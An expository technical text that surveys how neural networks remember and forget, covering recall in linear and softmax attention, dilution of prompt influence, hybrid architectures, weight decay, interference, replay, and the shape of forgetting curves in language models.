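Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text provides little training signal for recall. Only 1.7% of tokens in their sample completed a rare two-token phrase that had appeared earlier in the same context. In the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four linear architectures, while general language modeling got slightly worse.

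Per-channel gates can still be useful for language. Kimi Delta Attention, which uses them, was the worst model at copying random tokens, but it had the best overall recall of the four linear architectures after ordinary language training.

### Why a stored prompt loses influence

Softmax attention has no fixed-size matrix. It stores the key and value of every token and returns a weighted average of the values, with weights

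exp(qᵀkᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(qᵀkⱼ),

apart from a scaling constant. In a layer as wide as those in the copying task, this takes 2,048 numbers per token, so 64 tokens fill as much memory as the entire linear-attention matrix.

Old tokens can lose influence even though the layer never deletes them. If attention is uniform, a prompt of P tokens gets P/(P + t) of the weight after t more tokens. A 30-token prompt then has 23% of the weight after 100 more tokens and 2.9% after 1,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) calls this dilution.

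To measure its effect, Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal activations at each point in the text. Any difference must come from the prompts. The part of the difference that was consistent across texts shrank roughly as t^(−α), with the following exponents.

| Model | First layer, untrained | Last layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer, trained |
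|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With different prompts, the deepest layer measured in Pythia-410m had exponents of 0.35 before training and 0.60 after. At an exponent of 0.6, the difference shrinks by a factor of about 4 when the text becomes ten times as long, such as from 100 to 1,000 tokens. A constant gate of 0.99 would shrink it by a factor of about 8,500 over the same range.

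Influence declines more slowly in deeper layers because later tokens have absorbed information from the prompt and pass it on. Xiang calls this "relay" and finds that training suppresses it, which is why trained models forget the prompt faster than untrained ones. The rate of decline hardly depended on how much the prompts differed. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the decay exponent was 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences.

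Xiang also proves that, if attention scores are bounded and activations stay away from zero before normalization, the difference eventually shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are too large for this bound to constrain trained models at the lengths measured, so their exponents are empirical. Extrapolating them is risky because the decline slowed in the trained Qwen models as texts approached 2,048 tokens.

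Softmax attention can still recall a token after its weight has been diluted. If one key among 4,001 scores 10 points higher than the rest, it gets 85% of the attention, compared with 0.02% if all the scores are equal. A prompt can therefore lose influence while the text is about something else and regain it when a later token matches the prompt. This also explains how a softmax model can repeat a long passage almost perfectly, since each token it has just reproduced helps it find the next one.

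In Xiang's experiments, raising the prompt's attention scores to offset dilution removed or reversed the forgetting. A mild increase made models follow instructions more closely, but also more likely to repeat the instructions in their answers.

### Combining a matrix with stored tokens

Hybrid models use linear attention in most layers and softmax attention in the rest. The linear layers keep memory and computation low, while the softmax layers can retrieve exact details from far back in the sequence. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to compare six kinds of linear layer and several ratios of linear to softmax layers.

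At 1.3 billion parameters, the ratio of linear to softmax layers barely affected general language scores but strongly affected recall. Models with only linear layers scored between about 0.1 and 0.35 on a set of recall tests, compared with about 0.42 for a standard transformer. With three linear layers for each softmax layer, most architectures came close to the transformer's score or exceeded it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend ratios between 3:1 and 6:1, which reduce the memory for stored keys and values by a factor of four to seven.

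The choice of linear layer still matters. RetNet, whose decay does not depend on the text, had almost no recall even with softmax layers added. Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2, whose gates depend on each token, did best. The architectures also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. The models also processed at most 4,096 tokens, though other developers had already built hybrids with 400 billion parameters.

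Lindqvist and Orvieto's results suggest that softmax layers partly make up for recall that linear layers could have learned with different training. A Kimi Delta Attention model without any softmax layers, trained throughout with repeated sentences and reweighted tokens, extracted 48.9% of facts from documents, close to the 52.1% of an ordinarily trained softmax model.

A hybrid with full softmax layers doesn't have a fixed-size memory, because its store of keys and values grows with every token. If one layer in four uses softmax attention (a 3:1 ratio), the store grows a quarter as fast as a transformer's. Sliding-window hybrids avoid this growth by limiting softmax attention to recent tokens, so older tokens are kept only in compressed form. Deng and colleagues found that their additional gate also improved retrieval in three hybrids of this kind.

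## How fast do trained neural networks forget?

A network's weights carry over from one text to the next, unlike the matrix in a linear-attention layer. Further training can erode what the network has learned in two ways. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. Interference occurs when an update that helps with new data also changes the network's answers to old questions. The 1/k rate for linear tasks in sequence describes only forgetting from interference. Measurements on trained networks show that the number of training steps often doesn't predict well how much they forget.

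### Weight decay as a memory parameter

Engineers usually train large networks with AdamW, an optimizer that computes an update uₜ from recent gradients and also shrinks the weights. With learning rate η and decay coefficient c, each step is

wₜ = (1 − ηc)wₜ₋₁ − ηuₜ.

Wang and Aitchison, in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024), point out that this is an exponential average. Setting λ = 1 − ηc gives

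wₜ = λwₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(−uₜ/c),

which is the delivery firm's running average with rescaled updates in place of trip times. The memory length is 1/(ηc) steps. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give 0.1 as the typical value of c for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the memory length is then about 33,000 steps and the half-life about 23,000. If a run has ten times as many steps, this view recommends dividing c by ten, so that the memory covers the same share of the run.

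Weight decay matters much less in a short fine-tuning run. Over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and c = 0.1, it shrinks the original weights by only 0.1%.

The weights are an average of past updates, not of past data. An early update's influence fades on a known schedule, but the knowledge it added can survive if later data reinforce it, or disappear much sooner if later updates reverse it.

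### Where interference acts

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained language models further on Korean text without replaying any of their original data. To find which weights caused the forgetting, they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six models, without slowing the learning of Korean. The sixth model collapsed during training at its chosen learning rate.

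The affected tokens were rare in the new text. At each position, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all others. An English word that is never the correct token in Korean text therefore gets a long series of tiny gradients that lower its score. Adam, the part of AdamW that computes the updates, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so even a tiny gradient produces a nearly full step if its direction is consistent.

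Adam also adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, a consistent gradient of 10⁻⁷ produces 91% of a full step, but with an ε of 10⁻⁴, the same gradient produces 0.1%. Raising ε for the output embeddings alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5%, perhaps because the rest of the network had already adapted to the changed embeddings. Turning off weight decay made little difference in the two models where Han and colleagues tried it, so interference caused nearly all the forgetting there.

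### How often must an item return?

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, model what happens when data keep reinforcing an item while decay keeps weakening it. The learner stores each item as a number w, whose correct value is θ. The item appears at each step with probability p. If it appears, w moves a fraction η of the way to θ. Then w shrinks by a fraction δ, whether or not the item appeared:

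w ← (1 − δ)[w + ηx(θ − w)],

where x is 1 if the item appeared and 0 otherwise. Because x does not depend on w, the average strength W settles where

W = (1 − δ)[W + ηp(θ − W)].

Collecting the terms in W gives the retained fraction:

W/θ = (1 − δ)ηp/[δ + (1 − δ)ηp].

The forgetting factor is 1 − δ and the memory length is 1/δ. An item keeps half its full strength when its frequency p equals δ/[(1 − δ)η]. Rarer items keep less, and an item must appear nine times as often as this to keep 90%.

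Suppose the delivery firm trains such a learner on its orders to remember each customer's delivery instructions. If η = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the memory length is 1,000 orders and the threshold is 1% of orders.

| Customer's share of orders | Retained after 10,000 orders | Retained after 10,000 orders without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

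Longer training would eventually teach the learner every customer's instructions if there were no decay, but with decay, the values in the middle column have already reached their limit. If a customer stops ordering, the strength of their stored instructions halves every 693 orders from other customers.

Real networks store different items in shared weights. In a linear model that does the same, Gao and colleagues replace p with the strength of the data along each direction of the input. The model can then retain a rare item if common items use the same features.

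An experiment tested the idea on a small nonlinear network that had to learn 512 arbitrary associations, some much rarer than others. With δ = 0.012, the network retained only 1.3% of a group of rare associations at their normal frequency, but 82% when they appeared 3.4 times as often. This effect of frequency matches the model's prediction, but the formula for the threshold failed. Under the formula, doubling a small δ should double the exposure an item needs, but in the network it multiplied the required exposure by about eight. The experiment also used very strong decay, with a memory length of 83 steps instead of the tens of thousands typical of language models.

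Timing also affected retention. In another experiment, each run used the same examples, but extra repetitions of some associations came early, late or evenly throughout. Without decay, late repetition raised the average probability of a correct answer on those associations by only 0.02 compared with early repetition. With decay (δ = 0.012), late repetition raised it from 0.42 to 0.72 but lowered the probability for all other associations from 0.51 to 0.14.

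### Following a document through training

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how long a language model retains a document after training on it once. They re-ran a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, covering 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to replace some of the original training data and held out the other.

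The institute had already released a model trained on the original data in the same order, so the researchers could compare the two models' predictions. For each document, they took the difference in average log-probability per token between the models and subtracted the same difference for the held-out partner. This correction is important because inserting many scientific papers also improved predictions of papers the model had not read. That improvement was 0.042 nats per token, larger than the 0.023 a paper gained from being in the training data.

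At the end of the stage, documents that the model had read once and that appeared nowhere else in its training data had an average gain of 0.022 nats per token, which makes each token about 2% more likely. Banaei and colleagues also tested copies of the model saved every 1,000 updates and found that most of the early gains had disappeared. This forgetting was not visible in the end-of-stage results, where the gain was almost the same for documents inserted early and late.

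| When the document was inserted | Peak gain (nats per token) | Share of peak surviving | Implied final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero during the stage. Early documents therefore had a larger initial effect than late ones, but they also lost more of it because more training followed. These two differences nearly cancel in the final model, but they might not under another learning-rate schedule. The surviving shares are upper bounds because the first measurement came an average of 495 updates after insertion, when some forgetting had already happened.

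The gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of times the model read a document, from 0.023 nats per token for one reading to 0.726 for 32. In Gao and colleagues' formula, retained strength is also proportional to exposure when an item is far below the threshold. This supports the formula only weakly, since many models without decay would also predict proportional growth at first.

After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with the official recipe, 89% of the average gain remained.

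### Counting learning rate instead of steps

A training step with a high learning rate changes the weights more than one with a low rate. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting follows the learning rate summed over the steps since an item last appeared. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model to name which of 201 million web pages a search query leads to. They set weight decay to zero, so any forgetting came from later updates.

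The correct page usually stayed among the model's top ten answers until the learning rate, summed over training steps, reached about 0.29. Half of the pages had dropped out by 0.42, and nearly all by 0.56. Reaching 0.42 takes 12,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.000035 and 120,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. In one training round, the model remembered some items just as well as much more recent ones, even though 5,900 steps had followed them, because the learning rate was low during those steps.

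Xu and colleagues also varied the batch size (the number of examples per step) and scaled the learning rate in proportion. In a smaller model, 67% to 72% of the gain in log-probability remained as the accumulated learning rate rose from 0.035 to 0.21, regardless of batch size. Forgetting therefore depended on the size and number of updates, not on how many new examples the model had seen.

This suggests putting the most important data near the end of training, but not at the very end, when the learning rate is too low for the model to learn much from it. In one comparison, two sets of exposures had the same learning rate summed over the steps that followed them. Exposures at 79% of the peak learning rate improved accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and those at 35% by 0.3.

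*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to replay, which means training on some old data alongside the new. It measures time by the total distance the weights have moved and replays stored examples at increasing intervals on that scale. Across three sets of language tasks, a model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 61.5% with this method, 60.3% with an earlier method that also spaces out its replay, and 54.8% with replay at fixed intervals. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the new method also penalizes weight changes more strongly when the network is changing quickly.

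### Is the retention curve exponential or a power law?

Exponential forgetting removes the same fraction of what remains at every step, while power-law forgetting removes a smaller fraction as an item gets older. The OLMo 2 measurements fall between the two. Averaged over all insertion times, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. If each value is placed at the midpoint of its range, an exponential curve through the first and last values predicts 48% for the middle range, while a power law predicts 34%.

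These averages also mix different conditions, because only documents inserted early can reach an age of 12,000 updates and the learning rate was falling throughout. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models forget facts according to a power law in the number of training steps, and more slowly as the learning rate falls. Xu and colleagues argue that both findings follow if time is measured by accumulated learning rate.

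Forgetting is not a simple exponential in accumulated learning rate either. If a constant fraction of the gain faded per unit of accumulated learning rate, the decay of the early OLMo 2 documents would imply that the late documents kept about 98% of their peak, but they kept 82%. Some of the gain apparently fades quickly and the rest more slowly, as in synapse models that combine several speeds to produce power-law forgetting.

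The shape of the forgetting curve also depends on the test. The drop for the web pages was much more sudden than exponential decay. An exponential curve with half the pages lost at 0.42 would already have lost 38% at 0.29 and still have 40% left at 0.56. A page's probability can fall gradually without affecting a top-ten score until enough other pages overtake it.

Networks often don't forget individual items along a smooth curve. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two kinds of image classifier on eye scans and photographs of birds. After each pass through the data, they recorded whether the network classified each training image correctly. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of images showed the steady decline that an exponential curve requires. Among images that the network forgot at least once, the best-fitting exponential fit no better than a flat line at the average. A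 power law failed too, because the network often relearned images it had forgotten.

These images stayed in the training data, so the network had many chances to relearn them, and the study provides little evidence about tasks that never return. Images that the network forgot quickly in one run tended to be forgotten quickly in others, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 between the fitted decay rates. But using these rates to decide which images to train on more often did not reliably improve accuracy.

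Half-lives can be compared without choosing a formula for the decay, but they can mislead if the starting level is low. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied up to 500 successive edits to language models, each changing the weights to insert one new fact, such as a person's age. The table compares the half-lives of two editing methods, measured in number of later edits.

| Model | AlphaEdit: initial accuracy | AlphaEdit: half-life in edits | WISE: initial accuracy | WISE: half-life in edits |
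|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 56% | 39 | 2% | 52 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 236 | 2% | 82 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92% | 452 | 10% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | over 500 | 10% | 11 |

On Llama-3 8B, WISE has the longer half-life, but only because its accuracy takes 52 edits to fall from about 2% to 1%. The same method's half-life also varies more than tenfold between models, so these results don't give a general rate of forgetting per edit.

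Knowledge with a long half-life can still be very narrow. With AlphaEdit, DeepSeek-R1 7B answered 98% of questions about earlier edits correctly, but its accuracy fell by 93 percentage points when Gu and colleagues rephrased the questions. In a second test, on relationships between people, accuracy sometimes rose as edits accumulated, which neither an exponential nor a power-law decline can describe.

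An exponential law therefore accurately describes how the influence of one update fades under constant weight decay, and how Gao and colleagues' separate items are forgotten once they stop appearing. No measurement here supports it as a general law for knowledge in a network. A power law sometimes fits averages better, but its exponent depends on the learning-rate schedule, the mix of items and the test.

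### Suppressed behavior and lost knowledge

A network may stop giving an old answer long before it loses the features needed to produce it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several equivalent sequences. They trained transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of the rules but did not contradict them.

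In one experiment, three of the six rules for each symbol were deleted. The share of deleted rules in the text the model generated fell quickly from one half to nearly zero. But when a deleted rule appeared in its input, the model still treated it as equivalent to the others and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Different kinds of weight change explain the gap. Each Adam update moves a weight by about η. As with the drifting trip times, t steps in one direction add up to a distance of ηt, while random steps add up to only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance s is therefore

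s/η for consistent updates, and (s/η)² for random ones.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates (η) and found that the time to suppress a behavior was proportional to 1/η, while the time to lose the underlying features was proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as many steps and losing the features would take a hundred times as many.

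As a further check, they changed the loss so that suppressing deleted rules beyond a certain point no longer benefited the model. Suppression then stopped, but the features deteriorated at the same rate as before, which supports random drift as the cause. Weight decay can speed up this deterioration because it moves the weights away from their original values over about 1/(ηc) steps. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their original values can delay or prevent the deterioration.

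These results limit when accumulated learning rate can be used as a measure of time. Random drift should instead depend on the sum of the squared learning rates. The forgetting of web pages looks more like it comes from consistent updates, since raising the learning rate did not increase the loss per unit of accumulated learning rate.

Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, and its French features deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before the features deteriorated, but relearning was much harder afterward. In larger models trained to write code, the separation appeared only in some cases.

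In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 widely used language models' answers to each question before and after further training. They counted the answers that went from right to wrong and subtracted the number that lucky guesses would explain. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge.

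Some of the apparent losses were failures to use knowledge the model still had. A model specialized for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made its answer hard to extract. Including a few examples of the right format in the prompt reduced the problem. These results suggest that commercial training recipes cause less forgetting than the training used in many continual-learning experiments, though the models differ in too many ways to tell which part of the recipe helps.

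### What replay can and can't prevent

Replay trains the network to keep its old answers. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four tasks in sequence, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, the model lost its ability to do each earlier task, but with replay it could still do all of them. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the old ones, so replay needed no stored examples.

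Replaying self-generated text also worked about as well as replaying real text for preserving a language model's performance on general text. The model had 205 million parameters and learned mathematics after training on general web text. The replay loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' predictions on the replayed text. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

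The choice of loss matters more when the original data are unavailable. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a language for designing computer chips and replayed another model's training data. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions nearly eliminated forgetting. Training the model to predict the replayed text caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because that text was also new to the model.

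The frequency model suggests that replay protects common knowledge better than rare knowledge. In the delivery example, an old item must account for 1% of all training steps to keep half its strength. If one step in ten replays old orders at random, only customers who each placed at least 10% of those orders reach that threshold. Marek and colleagues mainly measured average loss and benchmark scores, which could hide the forgetting of many rare facts.

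Without replay, the learning rate affects how much a network forgets for the same amount of learning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained with higher learning rates did worse on tests of general ability, and their internal features had shifted further. They explain this by the effect of update size. As a single update gets larger, its benefit for the new task levels off, while the shift in features keeps growing roughly in proportion to the update.

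Lowering the learning rate η stops reducing forgetting below a certain point. Marek and colleagues found that the number of training steps then rises in inverse proportion to η, with no improvement in the result. This fits the picture of consistent and random updates, because for a fixed accumulated learning rate, random movement shrinks in proportion to √η while consistent movement stays the same. With replay, they could use a high learning rate and finish much sooner without the usual forgetting.

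Replay can't prevent forgetting in a network with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a six-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly English, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with replay, it could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without forgetting English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones with the same initial loss, although adding replay reduced forgetting more than increasing the model's size did.

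Capacity did not limit retention in the web-page study. Xu and colleagues estimate that their model stored 0.66 bits per parameter, while other researchers have measured 2 bits or more for facts that a model sees many times. Among items followed by equal amounts of training, increasing the number of pages from 8 million to 32 million did not reduce what the model retained about each one. A 0.6-billion-parameter model that saw each query 16 times ranked the correct page first for 67% of its training queries, compared with 64% for a 14-billion-parameter model that saw each query twice.

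However, repetition made the small model worse at queries it had not seen. Its accuracy on them fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16. Xu and colleagues also tested pages with many known queries, giving each page 16 training examples. Accuracy on new queries was 18.6% when the examples repeated two queries eight times each, and 30.6% when they used 16 different queries.
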